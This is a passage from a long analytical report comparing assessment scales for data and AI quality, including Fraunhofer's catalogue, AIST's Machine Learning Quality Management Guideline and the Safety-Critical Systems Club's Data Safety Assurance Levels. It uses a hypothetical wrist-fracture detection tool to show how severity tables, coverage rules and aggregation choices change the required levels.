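For the fracture tool, a better starting point is the damage that a failure could do. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, takes this approach. The assessor considers six dimensions, including fairness, reliability and data protection. For each one, the assessor asks what damage a malfunction could cause, including injury, and sets a "protection requirement" of low, medium or high. The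 assessor can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because an application whose errors did no damage could be replaced by one that gave random answers. The fracture tool would presumably need a "high" rating for reliability.

Poretschkin and colleagues set no fixed thresholds for these levels, because a figure that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Developers must propose and justify their own targets. This is consistent with the lack of established thresholds for medical data, but it means two products that both met a "high" requirement may have met quite different standards.

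Breier and colleagues look for the combination of scores that gives the most protection for the money, rather than setting a required level. They assume that cost rises steeply at first, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again near a perfect score. In their example with three safeguards, the best scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which by their formula cost about 55% as much as perfect scores. The calculation uses only the relative value of the things at risk, so doubling all the values would not change the answer. The assessor still has to judge afterwards whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a product that can injure people, that judgement seems more important than the calculation and should probably come first. Japan's Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, for instance, starts from the possible harm.

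### What counts as evidence, and who assesses

Poretschkin and colleagues accept documents, test reports and process descriptions, depending on the measure the developer has taken. A scale also needs a way to show how strong the evidence for a grade is. Naik and colleagues record this separately from the grade. They give each of 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise go on forever, a rating from 0 to 3 for how good the safeguard is. A code then shows the type of evidence the assessor used, from documentation, the weakest, through program code and test runs, to tests by a third party independent of both the developer and the assessor.

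Naik and colleagues mainly argue that a safeguard somebody has described differs from one that somebody has seen working, and that the difference is lost in a single number. Their scoring formula divides the rating by 3 and multiplies the result by a credit for the evidence, which is 0.50 for documentation and 0.70 for code. A strong safeguard that exists only in documentation therefore scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that the assessor found in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. For this reason, they publish the ratings and the evidence side by side. They also limit an agent to 2 of the 7 possible stripes until test runs have demonstrated its safety behaviours.

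The same separation would be useful for data. One maker might give its labels the top grade because, according to its own records, two radiologists read every image. Another might have a middling grade from an outside team that reread 500 images chosen at random. A hospital would probably do better to trust the second grade, but it could do so only if each grade included the source of its evidence.

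Designers also need a rule for items that nobody could check, and the 2026 scales use different ones. Naik and colleagues report a range when they can't tell whether an agent meets a requirement. They did this for 12 of the 30 public agents they graded, because the language models acting as judges lacked the necessary files. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) leaves such items out of its averages.

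*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) rates how well an organisation's records can answer questions about a decision that an AI agent made, such as who authorised it. Nobody can recover the agent's internal reasoning, so Solozobov substitutes a record of what the agent knew and was allowed to do, and counts the reasoning item as complete. This choice is defensible, but it adds about 14 percentage points to the completeness score each time, because each of the seven items counts for a seventh. The lowest average in Solozobov's trial was 53.6%, and it would have been 39.3% if the item had scored zero.

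Finally, the designers of a scale must decide who assesses the evidence. Booking.com began with survey forms. Later, software graded its systems every month from a central register, and people judged only the readability and structure of the code. This takes little effort and treats every system alike, but the software can grade only what the register contains. Department heads receive monthly reports that compare their systems with the company average. According to Castelli and colleagues, the reports worked as an implicit leaderboard and encouraged teams to invest in quality. They may also encourage teams to do the minimum that meets the wording of a requirement.

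A buyer has more reason to want an outside assessor. Poretschkin and colleagues consider an assessment more trustworthy when an independent expert runs tests instead of relying on the developer's results. Naik and colleagues allow developers to grade their own agents, but they require every result to be labeled with whether the assessor was the developer, an adopter or an independent party. A data label could include the same information with very little effort, though this wouldn't show whether two independent assessors would agree.

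### How to combine the scores

Suppose the maker of the fracture tool grades its dataset from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The dataset scores 4 for complete records, 4 for labels, 4 for image quality, 4 for documented origin and 1 for coverage, because it includes hardly any children. The table compares it with two other invented datasets:

| Dataset | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
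| A: excellent except for coverage | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 |
| B: good throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| C: poor throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Dataset A is the best and close to perfect when judged by its mean score, but no better than C when judged by its minimum score. The aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one level, matters more here than any single score.

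The mean is hard to interpret because the grades are ordinal, and nobody has measured the distance between one step and the next. The designers could just as well have numbered the same five steps 0, 1, 5, 8 and 9. Every step would keep its rank, but A's mean would become (9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 1)/5 = 7.4 and B's would become 8.0, so B would overtake A although neither dataset had changed. Ranking by the minimum would still place B above A, and A level with C.

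Booking.com uses both approaches. It calculates a quality score from the gaps between a system and the full requirements:

Q = 100 × (1 − Σg / 2N)

Here N is the number of requirements, and g is 0 if a system fully meets a requirement, 1 if it meets only the minimal version and 2 if it meets neither. The formula takes a mean, and it counts a small gap as exactly half of a large one. For the maturity level, by contrast, a single unmet requirement can keep a system at a lower level.

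One of the sample reports shows how much the score and the level can differ. The system has two large gaps and four small ones, so its score is 100 × (1 − 8/50) = 84. Its level is 1 out of 5 because its code has no automated tests. If the team closed all four small gaps, the score would rise to 92, but the level would stay at 1. If the team instead wrote tests for a fifth of the code, the score would rise only to 86, but the system would reach level 2. A customer who saw only the score of 84 would not know that the system was four levels below its requirement.

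Solozobov takes the minimum as the overall level because a high average can conceal a critical gap. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, for example, a perfect log of its commands won't show an auditor who gave it permission. The argument is convincing where strength in one dimension cannot make up for weakness in another. Coverage is a clear case, since more data from adult wrists won't show how the tool performs on children. The argument is weaker where dimensions can partly compensate for each other, as when a larger dataset makes up for some random labelling mistakes.

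The minimum rule also has costs:

- It discards information. Datasets A and C get the same level, although A needs one improvement and C needs five.
- It gives no credit for improving anything except the lowest score.
- It becomes harsher as a scale grows. If a dataset had a 90% chance of reaching level 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, it would reach level 3 overall with a probability of 59% for five dimensions and about 6% for METRIC's 26. Real dimensions are not independent, but the direction is the same.
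- It assumes that a 1 means something equally serious on every dimension. A 1 for coverage might make the fracture tool unsafe for children, while a 1 for the age of the images might hardly matter.

The result also depends on which dimensions count. Solozobov takes the minimum only over those that the questions at hand test. This is sensible, because a clinic that treats only adults doesn't need children's X-rays, but it also lets a maker raise its level by narrowing the questions.

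A common compromise is to take the mean and add a floor that every dimension must reach. Surve and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They invented a robotics company, checked its records against 159 questions based on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and found that it conformed on 143. They then graded the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including monitoring and improvement. To count as "high assurance", a practice needed a mean of at least 2.5 on three of them. Finally they changed only the aggregation rule or the threshold and counted again:

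| Rule for "high assurance" | Practices that qualify, out of 143 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three dimensions at least 2.50 (baseline) | 49 | 34.3% |
| Same mean, at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| Same mean, at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
| Mean at least 2.50, and no dimension below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Mean of all five dimensions at least 2.50 | 66 | 46.2% |

The largest share of practices rated high assurance is about twice the smallest, although the evidence and scores were the same under every rule. Surve and colleagues correctly point out that most practices fell short of high assurance under every rule, but the variation is more worrying for anyone who has to act on an individual grade. The floor excluded only six practices. Moving the threshold by 0.25 affected 14 or 17 practices, depending on the direction, and adding two dimensions on which the company happened to be strong raised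 another 17 to high assurance.

If assessors give whole-number scores, each 0.25 step between thresholds requires a full extra grade on one dimension. The total for three dimensions must also be a whole number, so the three thresholds require totals of 7, 8 and 9 out of 12.

Naik and colleagues also found that minimum requirements affected the final levels more than the score weights did. They calculate a weighted score for each agent, then apply minimum requirements that can hold the agent at a lower level. Of the 30 agents, 19 had scores high enough for at least three stripes, but none received more than two. Changing the weights altered at most one agent's final level, while lowering the minimum rating for the main safety capabilities from 2 to 1 altered 13.

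Solozobov rates records of decisions, Surve and colleagues rate governance practices, and Naik and colleagues rate released software, so none of the three scales grades datasets. Their thresholds are uncalibrated, and the company in the second study is fictional. The findings about thresholds may therefore not hold in the same proportions for datasets. But the same arithmetic applies, and a data scale whose designers have not tried other thresholds could be just as sensitive to the ones they chose.

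Assessors can also work without a formula. Poretschkin and colleagues have the assessor list the remaining gaps and argue whether each is acceptable, given the protection requirement for its dimension. A gap does not automatically mean failure, particularly if closing it would make something else worse. This approach handles unusual cases better than a mean or a minimum, but the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's reasoning, and there is no number for buyers to compare.

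For the fracture tool, it is probably most useful to set a required level for each dimension and report every shortfall. The maker might need 4 for labels, 3 for coverage of each age group and only 1 for the age of the images. Dataset A would then fall two levels short on coverage. If only one result could be reported, "does not meet the requirements for children" would be more informative than either 3.4 or 1. This approach depends on someone being able to justify the required levels by working out how the tool could miss a fracture and what the data would need to contain to prevent that.

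## How does one complete scale turn a hazard into data requirements?

A developer who follows AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) starts with the harm that a system could do and ends with a list of tasks for its data. AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, is a public research body. It published the first edition in Japanese in June 2020, and the 2023 English text translates the third. The fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), came out in Japanese in December 2023, but in August 2026 the guideline's web page still listed the English version of that edition as "to be published".

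The guideline is voluntary. AIST mainly expects companies to use it when they agree with a contractor on how good a system must be. It also hopes buyers will use the levels to judge whether a product is safe, and that certification schemes will take them as a starting point.

The guideline distinguishes three kinds of quality. Quality in use concerns the whole product, such as a car that avoids obstacles. External quality is what the product needs from its learned component, such as recognising objects in any weather. Internal quality, which supports the other two, covers what developers can inspect or control while building the component, including its data. AIST doubts that a single number can measure an external quality such as safety, so it asks developers to work on nine internal qualities and treat the results as evidence of external quality.

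For safety, the route from harm to data has four steps:

1. Developers judge how badly a wrong output could hurt someone and whether a person could prevent the harm. A table turns the two answers into an AI safety level (AISL) for the system.
2. They decide whether the learned component needs the same level as the system.
3. They look up which level, Lv 1, 2 or 3, that AISL demands for each internal quality.
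4. They carry out the tasks listed under that level.

AISL and Lv are both required levels, not achieved ones.

### From harm to a safety level

The table for injuries looks like this, with the wording shortened:

| Expected harm | Nobody can avoid it | Human oversight can avoid it | A human always checks or operates by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people die at once | analysis | analysis | analysis |
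| One person dies or is injured | analysis | analysis | analysis |
| Permanent disability | analysis | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | analysis | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

In the cells marked "analysis", developers first carry out a functional-safety analysis under IEC 61508 or the equivalent standard for their industry. If the analysis gives the learned component a SIL, the AISL has the same number. Safety engineers normally make no distinctions below SIL 1. AIST added three levels there because many uses of machine learning, such as online services and smart devices, can do only minor damage. The decimals indicate only the order of the levels.

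Taken literally, the second row would make most of the rows below it pointless, because every serious injury is also an injury to one person. AIST presumably means the row to cover accidents that could kill.

Another table does the same for financial harm. Serious injury and "considerable" financial damage are both rated AISL 1 if human oversight can avoid them, so a customer who sees only the level can't tell whether the risk is physical or financial.

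Neither table accounts for how often a dangerous situation arises. A fault that could injure one patient a year gets the same level as one that could injure a thousand. AIST's fourth edition allows developers to set a different level through a risk assessment when frequency matters.

The learned component normally takes the level of the whole system, with two exceptions. Its level is 0 if it cannot affect the system's safety. Its level is one step lower than the system's if conventional software monitors and corrects its output, and developers have confirmed by conventional methods that this software is good enough. For example, in an automated trading system, a few lines of conventional code can block any order above a fixed size, whatever the model recommends. If the system is at AISL 1, the model then needs only AISL 0.2.

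This rule is sensible because engineers have long experience of checking ordinary code, but it helps little with the fracture tool. Ordinary software could read a patient's age from the file and reject X-rays of children, which would prevent one kind of misuse. But it couldn't correct a missed fracture, because a program that could recognise missed fractures would make the tool unnecessary.

### What each level asks of the data

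Developers start by listing attributes, which are features of a situation that could affect the output, and the values that each can take. For a model that recognises traffic lights from a moving car, weather is an attribute and fog is one of its values. Developers also strike out combinations that cannot occur. In AIST's example of snow in Tokyo, they can strike out snow in summer but have to keep snow in winter or spring, although it is rare. Without this distinction between impossible and rare combinations, nobody can tell later whether a gap in the data is acceptable. The maker of the fracture tool could strike out children if it sold only to clinics for adults, but not if it sold to emergency departments in general.

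Four of the internal qualities then set requirements for the data:

- Coverage of cases: the plan for the data includes the right kinds of situation, or "cases".
- Coverage of datasets: each case has enough data, with enough variety within it.
- Uniformity: the cases appear in the data about as often as in real use.
- Adequacy: each example and its label are correct, up to date and suitable for the purpose.

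The requirements for each level come to roughly this:

| Quality | Lv 1, for AISL 0.1 | Lv 2, for AISL 0.2 | Lv 3, for AISL 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of cases | Set a case for each major risk factor, for risks that combine several factors, and for serious risks in important surroundings | Also combine each particularly important risk factor with every value of the other attributes | Choose a standard of coverage for the attributes, as strict as the use and the severity of the risk require |
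| Coverage of datasets | Choose sources and samples that should be free of bias, record how, and check that every case has enough data | Also estimate how often each case occurs, compare the data with the estimate, and check the variety within each case | Also obtain some indicator of the variety within each case |
| Uniformity | Check that risky cases have enough data, and consider extra weight for rare ones (level S1) | Also plan the amount of data for each case from its estimated frequency (level S2) | Same as for AISL 0.2 (level S2) |
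| Adequacy | Check the source, write labelling rules, and have labellers share one standard or check each other's work | Also bring data preparation under quality control, and decide in advance how much labels may vary | Also analyse the risks in the design of the labels, and double-check or audit work by outside labellers |

AISL 0 calls for none of this.

Most of the entries describe activities such as checking, recording and planning, so Lv 3 mainly rates the rigour of the process, although a few tasks examine the dataset itself. AIST prefers numerical evaluation where possible, but it does not define "enough" numerically. A maker that collected 50 images for each case and one that collected 5,000 could both claim Lv 3.

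Lv 1 also lets developers who can't find enough data for a case loosen their standard of coverage, if they record what must be checked later in tests of the whole system. Some cases are too rare to collect, so a rule like this seems unavoidable. A maker with no X-rays of children could use it too, but an assessor could at least see from the record where to look.

Under the adequacy requirements, whether a label is suitable depends on what the system is for, so AIST wants developers to re-evaluate existing data whenever the intended use or the surroundings change. If the maker of the fracture tool extended it to children, it would have to revise its labelling rules for adults, which would not cover growth plates.

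AIST expects industries to write more specific versions for their own uses. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, is a comparable guide for petroleum and chemical plants. Its revision added seven worked examples covering all five of its use cases, according to *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary from Japan's health and labour ministry (MHLW). Makers of medical tools would probably need a similar guide to interpret "enough" consistently.

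### Covering pairs instead of every combination

The requirements for coverage of cases are based on an idea from software testing. In AIST's traffic-light example, three light colours, two times of day (day and night) and six kinds of weather make 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 combinations. A developer could collect data for all 36, but real systems often have ten or more attributes, and the number of combinations can reach the millions.

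Pairwise coverage is less demanding. Every value of one attribute has to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. There are 3 × 6 = 18 pairs of colour and weather, and no single case can contain two of them, so the developer needs at least 18 cases. Eighteen are also enough, if the developer spreads day and night well:

| Weather | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | day | night | day |
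| Cloudy | night | day | night |
| Light rain | day | night | day |
| Heavy rain | night | day | night |
| Snow | day | night | day |
| Fog | night | day | night |

Each colour and each kind of weather occurs both by day and by night, so these 18 cases cover every pair.

The plan omits some combinations of three values. It includes a red light in snow by day but not a red light in snow at night, which may well be more dangerous. Triple-wise coverage would include the night case because it requires every combination of three values, but with only three attributes that means covering all 36 cases.

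The reduction in test cases grows quickly with more attributes. AIST's other example is a model that predicts a shop's sales from five kinds of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and whether there is an event nearby. These make 1,400 combinations, but 35 well-chosen cases can cover every pair of values. The English third edition gives 700 combinations, an error that the fourth edition corrects.

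At Lv 2, developers only have to pair the particularly important risk factors with everything else. If snow were the only such factor for the traffic lights, three cases in snow would be enough: green by day, yellow at night and red by day. At Lv 3, developers choose a standard for the attributes in general, such as pairwise or triple-wise. AIST doesn't set a minimum, so one developer could plan 18 cases for these traffic lights and another 36. Each would have to justify the choice by the severity of the risk.

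For the fracture tool, pairwise coverage would close some gaps. If age group, diagnosis and type of X-ray machine are all attributes, the data must include children with and without fractures, and children X-rayed on every type of machine. But the method can't supply an attribute that nobody has listed. AIST warns that developers who overlook a situation at this stage will have few chances to notice before the final tests or real use. At Lv 3 they have to search earlier studies for relevant attributes and risks, and carry out an analysis such as a fault tree, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both tasks make it more likely that somebody will think of children, but neither guarantees it.

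### Rare snow in Tokyo

Even with a good plan, the developer must still decide how much data to collect for each case. In a uniform dataset, each case is as common as in real use. Models trained on uniform data generally make the most accurate predictions on average, but such data contain few examples of rare cases. If it snows in Tokyo on two days a year, a uniform sample of 10,000 images of traffic lights will include about 55 with snow. Spread over three colours and two times of day, that is roughly nine images for each combination. AIST's guideline gives the extreme example of an event that occurs once in a million times. To get 100 examples of it in a uniform dataset, a developer would have to collect 100 million data points.

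AIST resolves the conflict between coverage and uniformity by considering the harm a wrong prediction could cause. A self-driving car has to recognise a red light even on Tokyo's two snowy days a year, so its developers may include far more snow in the training data than the city gets. For a Tokyo shop that wants to predict its sales, uniformity should probably come first, because a bad prediction on a snowy day injures nobody, and extra snowy-day data could make predictions worse on the other 363 days and lower the average profit.

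This explains why levels S1 and S2, which come under "uniformity", mostly concern whether risky cases have enough data, and why S1 requires developers to consider departing from uniformity when those cases have too little. For applications where average performance matters most, AIST has separate levels, E1 and E2, which call for data that match the real distribution. A product may need both kinds. If it has to meet E2, its developers must also consider how much giving extra weight to rare cases will worsen the system's performance in ordinary ones.

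The maker of the fracture tool faces the same choice. Suppose a break in one of the small wrist bones appears on 1 X-ray in 500. The maker's 40,000 images then include about 80 examples. To get 200, it must either collect the next 60,000 X-rays as they come or search hospital records for 120 more examples. The search is much cheaper, and S1 and S2 lead to it.

However, extra examples of rare cases can distort test results. Suppose that a model misreads 10% of traffic lights in snow and 1% in other weather. On a test set in which a fifth of the images show snow, its error rate is 2.8%. On Tokyo's streets, with two days of snow a year, it would be about 1.05%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only one may misunderstand it. It is safer to report the error rate for each case and then weight the cases by how often they occur.

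### The fracture tool and a cancer tool

Suppose the maker of the fracture tool counts a missed fracture as a serious injury. The level then depends on how it describes the human's part:

| Human's part | AISL | Level for coverage and adequacy | Level for uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can avoid the harm | Depends on a functional-safety analysis | Depends on the analysis | Depends on the analysis |
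| Oversight can avoid the harm | 1 | Lv 3 | S2 |
| A human always checks | 0.2 | Lv 2 | S2 |

The data are the same 40,000 images in every row. If the maker can justify the last row instead of the one above it, it doesn't have to set a standard of coverage for attributes in general or obtain an indicator of the variety within each case. It can also skip the risk analysis of the labels and the extra check on outside labellers.

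The required level should depend on the whole system, so a lower one is reasonable if a human check reliably reduces the harm from the tool's errors. But it isn't obvious which row of the table applies to this tool. A doctor or nurse always looks at the X-ray, which suggests the last row, but this check is probably weakest when the tool has marked nothing. The radiologist's reading is a better check but may come a day late, so it seems closer to oversight that can avoid all or most of the harm. The table doesn't account for how often a check succeeds, so a maker can argue for the lower level by pointing out that somebody always looks.

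The severity is also debatable. A patient whose bone heals in the wrong position may never regain full movement in the wrist. If the maker counts that as a permanent disability, the AISL is 2 with oversight and 1 with a constant human check. The same tool can therefore need anything from Lv 2 to a level for which no complete data requirements exist. In AIST's example of how to divide the work, the contractor proposes the target levels and the client reviews them. Where the maker decides alone, a hospital should ask for the reasoning behind the AISL before giving the number much weight.

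The level should also change when the hospital's routine changes. AIST describes products that run under human supervision at first and without it later, and requires the quality goals to change at the same time. Suppose an emergency department switches from having a radiologist read every X-ray within minutes to next-day readings. The required level for the tool's data may then rise, even though the tool is unchanged.

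Requirements other than safety can also set the data level. If the hospital's contract specifies a minimum detection rate, the tool falls under the higher of AIST's performance levels, which calls for at least Lv 2 in coverage and adequacy. Fairness has its own levels, but AIST treats a requirement that a product be safe for people of every sex and build as a matter of safety. Its reason also applies to age. A maker could give children and adults the same miss rate by making the tool worse for adults, which would be fair in a narrow sense but would help no one.

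A tool that looks for tumours in a cancer-screening programme needs a functional-safety analysis, because a missed cancer can kill the patient and all three columns of the table require that analysis when death is possible. Even if a radiologist reads every image, the maker can't take a low AISL directly from the table. The maker may be able to count the radiologist as a safeguard in the analysis, but would then have to justify how much risk the reading removes. This treats human checks more strictly than the table does for the fracture tool, and seems the better approach. If the analysis assigns SIL 1 to the learned component, the AISL is 1 and the data need Lv 3. If it assigns SIL 2, the component falls in the part of the scale that AIST hasn't finished.

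### Where the requirements stop

For AISL 2 to 4, AIST's third edition says little about data except that further requirements should be examined. AIST does not expect a learned component to need AISL 3 or 4. If an analysis produces either level, AIST advises developers to redesign the system so that it depends less on the component. This advice is probably right, because even good image classifiers make errors far more often than the SIL 1 band permits.

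The main gap in the scale is at AISL 2, which has no complete set of criteria. AIST accepts that a learned component may need this level, and the tables assign it directly to some systems, including those that could permanently disable someone if human oversight failed. The maker of such a system, for example a cancer tool at AISL 2, would know that Lv 3 isn't enough but not what else is required. The scale is therefore most detailed for systems that can do moderate harm.

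In the fourth edition, AIST keeps both tables and still leaves the additional data requirements for AISL 2 to 4 to future work. It now states explicitly that it sets no criteria for AISL 3 and 4 for the time being. The number of internal qualities rises from nine to 14. One of the new ones concerns datasets, but its requirements cover fairness and privacy, not safety.

Developers who build on somebody else's model may also be unable to inspect its training data. According to AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, a generative AI annex to the fourth edition, quality management then needs facts about the original data that only the supplier knows. The annex recommends choosing a supplier that discloses enough for the developer to manage quality. If the maker of the fracture tool adapted a general image model whose supplier disclosed nothing, it could apply Lv 1 to 3 only to the images it had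 added itself.

The Japanese government's newer guide to data quality uses AIST's structure but not its levels. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) wrote the *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) with the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-funded body. The first version appeared in March 2025, and version 1.02, of May 2026, mainly turned the slides into text. An appendix summarises the fourth edition of AIST's guideline. It explains quality in use, external quality and internal quality, and treats data quality as part of internal quality, but it leaves out AISL and Lv 1 to 3.

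Japan AISI recommends a "risk-based approach" instead of levels. For high-risk uses, organisations should check matters such as the data's origin, representativeness and bias "with particular care". The guidebook also lists points to check and examples of bad practice for each characteristic. One bad example under "balance" is the over-representation of one age group, which is exactly the problem with the fracture tool's data. Under "representativeness", Japan AISI warns against ignoring rare but critical conditions and notes that representative data are not always balanced, because the real world isn't. This is close to AIST's point about snow in Tokyo.

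A checklist like this is easier to use than AIST's tables, and it might well help somebody notice that children are missing from the data. But it doesn't specify how much more care a cancer tool needs than a fracture tool, or give a buyer a level to ask for. Japan AISI doesn't present it as a standard, and warns that using it doesn't guarantee conformity with any standard or compliance with the law. A hospital that wants to specify a required level in a contract would still have to use AIST's tables and, for anything above AISL 1, write some of the requirements itself.

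## How do safety engineers in other industries set a level for data?

AIST's data requirements are complete only up to AISL 1, so anyone who needs a stricter level needs other guidance. The broadest alternative is *Data Safety Guidance* from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a UK-based network of engineers, academics and regulators. The guidance applies to any industry and to all data that could contribute to an accident, including the layout of railway signals and the images used to train a tumour detector. Engineers who follow it give each dataset, or part of one, a Data Safety Assurance Level (DSAL) from 0 to 4.

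The 2017 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* opens with an accident at Kathmandu airport in March 2015. A Turkish Airlines jet touched down left of the runway's centre line, with one set of wheels off the paved surface, and its nose gear collapsed in the soft soil. The cause was inaccurate, out-of-date coordinates in the jet's navigation database. According to the club, most industries, with the notable exception of aviation, had hardly considered data as something separate.

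### A level from severity and likelihood

Engineers first list the data that the system uses or produces, in units as broad as "patient data" or as narrow as a blood group. For each unit they ask what could happen if it lost a property such as accuracy, timeliness or traceability. They rate the severity of the harm and its likelihood, then look up the DSAL. The default matrix in version 3.7, from February 2025, looks like this (the definitions also cover environmental damage):

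| Severity | Harm to people | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury or discomfort for one or two people | DSAL 1 | DSAL 0 | DSAL 0 |
| Moderate | Minor injuries to several people, or one serious injury | DSAL 2 | DSAL 1 | DSAL 0 |
| Significant | Minor injuries to many people, or a few serious injuries | DSAL 3 | DSAL 2 | DSAL 1 |
| Major | Serious injuries to a number of people, or one death | DSAL 4 | DSAL 3 | DSAL 2 |
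| Catastrophic | Several deaths | DSAL 4 | DSAL 4 | DSAL 3 |

Unlike SIL 3, DSAL 3 has no permitted number of dangerous failures per hour. The Safety-Critical Systems Club designed the DSAL scale for situations where a failure rate may not be available. It describes a DSAL as "an indicator for the level of rigour that an assurance argument requires", so the level refers to the rigour required rather than the rigour achieved.

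Without failure rates, assessors judge likelihood from five characteristics:

- Proximity: how directly an error in the data would lead to an accident.
- Dependency: how far the application relies on the data.
- Prevention: how easily developers can guard against errors.
- Detection: whether other people or systems would notice an error before an accident.
- Correction: how easily the system can correct an error or work around it.

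Each characteristic that applies gets a rating of high, medium or low, and the lowest rating becomes the overall likelihood. Using the lowest rating makes sense if one good defence is enough to prevent the accident, and assessors may count a defence only if it is actually in place. However, the default definitions rate detection by how many others check the data, not by how many errors they catch, so a check that misses most errors could lower the level as much as one that misses hardly any.

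Aviation engineers can sometimes replace one function at a high assurance level with two independent functions at lower levels. The club rules out similar substitutions for DSALs. If a system has two independent sources for the same information, it depends less on each, and the dependency rating already reflects this.

The club's worked example is an invented IT system for community health services. The maker assesses the data it will use to test the system. It rates the severity as moderate because a fault could delay the diagnosis of a serious condition. It rates the likelihood as medium because later trials in clinics should catch errors, which gives DSAL 1. The health organisation that buys the system assesses the results that hospitals will send to it. It also rates the severity as moderate, but it rates the likelihood as high because it sees few chances to catch a wrong result once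 the system has received it. These data therefore need DSAL 2.

Before this step, both organisations fill in a questionnaire about their overall risk from data, which helps them decide how much effort to spend. The maker scores 26 and the buyer 43. Ten points of the 17-point difference come from the question about responsibility, because the maker plans to sell the system on terms that leave patient safety to the buyer. The score may be useful for planning, but it partly measures who would be blamed for an accident, even though the terms of sale don't make an error any less dangerous to a patient.

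### What changes from one level to the next

The DSAL determines which treatments the club recommends. Its general list has 13 measures, such as defining who owns the data, recording how far each source can be trusted and documenting that the data meet their requirements. Counting the recommendations shows how uneven the steps are:

| Number of measures | DSAL 1 | DSAL 2 | DSAL 3 | DSAL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
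| Highly recommended | 3 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| Recommended | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| No general recommendation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On this list, DSAL 1 and DSAL 2 are almost the same, as are DSAL 3 and DSAL 4. Nearly everything changes between DSAL 2 and DSAL 3, so an assessor's choice between those two levels matters much more than a choice between DSAL 1 and DSAL 2.

For highly regulated or safety-critical systems, the club offers longer tables of techniques, in which the steps are more gradual. A few of the techniques could apply to the fracture tool's images:

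| Technique | DSAL 1 | DSAL 2 | DSAL 3 | DSAL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review of the data | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Comparison with physical measurements in the real world | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Checks on a statistical sample | – | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
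| Check by a separate person or system | – | – | recommended | highly recommended |
| Reuse of test data that another project has thoroughly assured | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Test data produced by informal means | recommended | recommended | – | – |

A dash means that the club gives no general advice and leaves the decision to the project. Below DSAL 3, the maker of the fracture tool would get no general recommendation to have a second radiologist check its labels. That threshold seems high for medical images, since experts often disagree about them.

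For the entry on reuse, the club adds that developers should establish that the earlier assurance carries over to the new project. For example, assurance for data on adults' wrists would not carry over to a project on children's wrists.

These tables sort data into five categories, including test data and the live data that pass through a system, but there is no separate category for training data. Users may add categories and techniques, and may use alternatives to those listed. In the worked example, the maker plans to give a written reason for each technique it leaves out. This process produces a record of what the maker did and why, but it sets no minimum number of images or labels.

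### The fracture tool in the matrix

Suppose the fracture tool is on sale to emergency departments in general, and that its training images include hardly any children. An assessor who uses the default definitions might rate that gap as follows:

| Characteristic | Finding | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Using the tool on a child could lead to a missed fracture | Medium |
| Dependency | The tool relies completely on its training images | High |
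| Prevention | Software could reject children's X-rays, but nobody has installed such a check | Does not count |
| Detection | A radiologist reads the same X-ray, perhaps a day later | Medium |
| Correction | The hospital can call the child back and treat the fracture late | Medium |

The lowest rating is medium. The severity is harder to settle because it depends on how many patients the assessor counts. One missed fracture is one serious injury, so the severity is moderate and the images need DSAL 1. The health organisation in the club's example gave the same rating to delayed treatment that could cause serious injury. But the gap in the data affects every child who is X-rayed with the tool. If the assessor expects a few serious injuries, the severity is significant and the level is DSAL 2, and if the assessor expects "a number of" them, the severity is major and the level is DSAL 3.

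The default definitions don't specify a period or a number of hospitals. The tool might contribute to one serious injury in one department over a year, but it could contribute to many in 200 hospitals over five years. The higher levels seem more appropriate for a product on general sale, because every copy has the same systematic fault. Still, the matrix takes account of the number of victims, which mostly doesn't affect the level in AIST's table for the AISL.

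The likelihood is also open to argument. The maker might claim that "many other people" check for errors, because a nurse, a doctor and a radiologist all see the X-ray. That would make the likelihood low and reduce each of the three results by one level. The same images and tool could therefore be rated anywhere from DSAL 0 to DSAL 3.

The maker could better justify a low likelihood by adding the missing age check. If the recorded ages are right, the check would deal with the gap in children's images, but not with wrong labels on adult X-rays. Those labels would need their own assessment, and the result might well be higher.

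### Version 4.0 and machine learning

The Safety-Critical Systems Club published version 4.0 of its *Data Safety Guidance* in February 2026, in three volumes. The first contains the requirements, the second explains how to meet them and the third gives background. The club says the process is substantially the same, but it has turned some earlier advice into requirements, so a project that conformed to an older version may not conform to this one.

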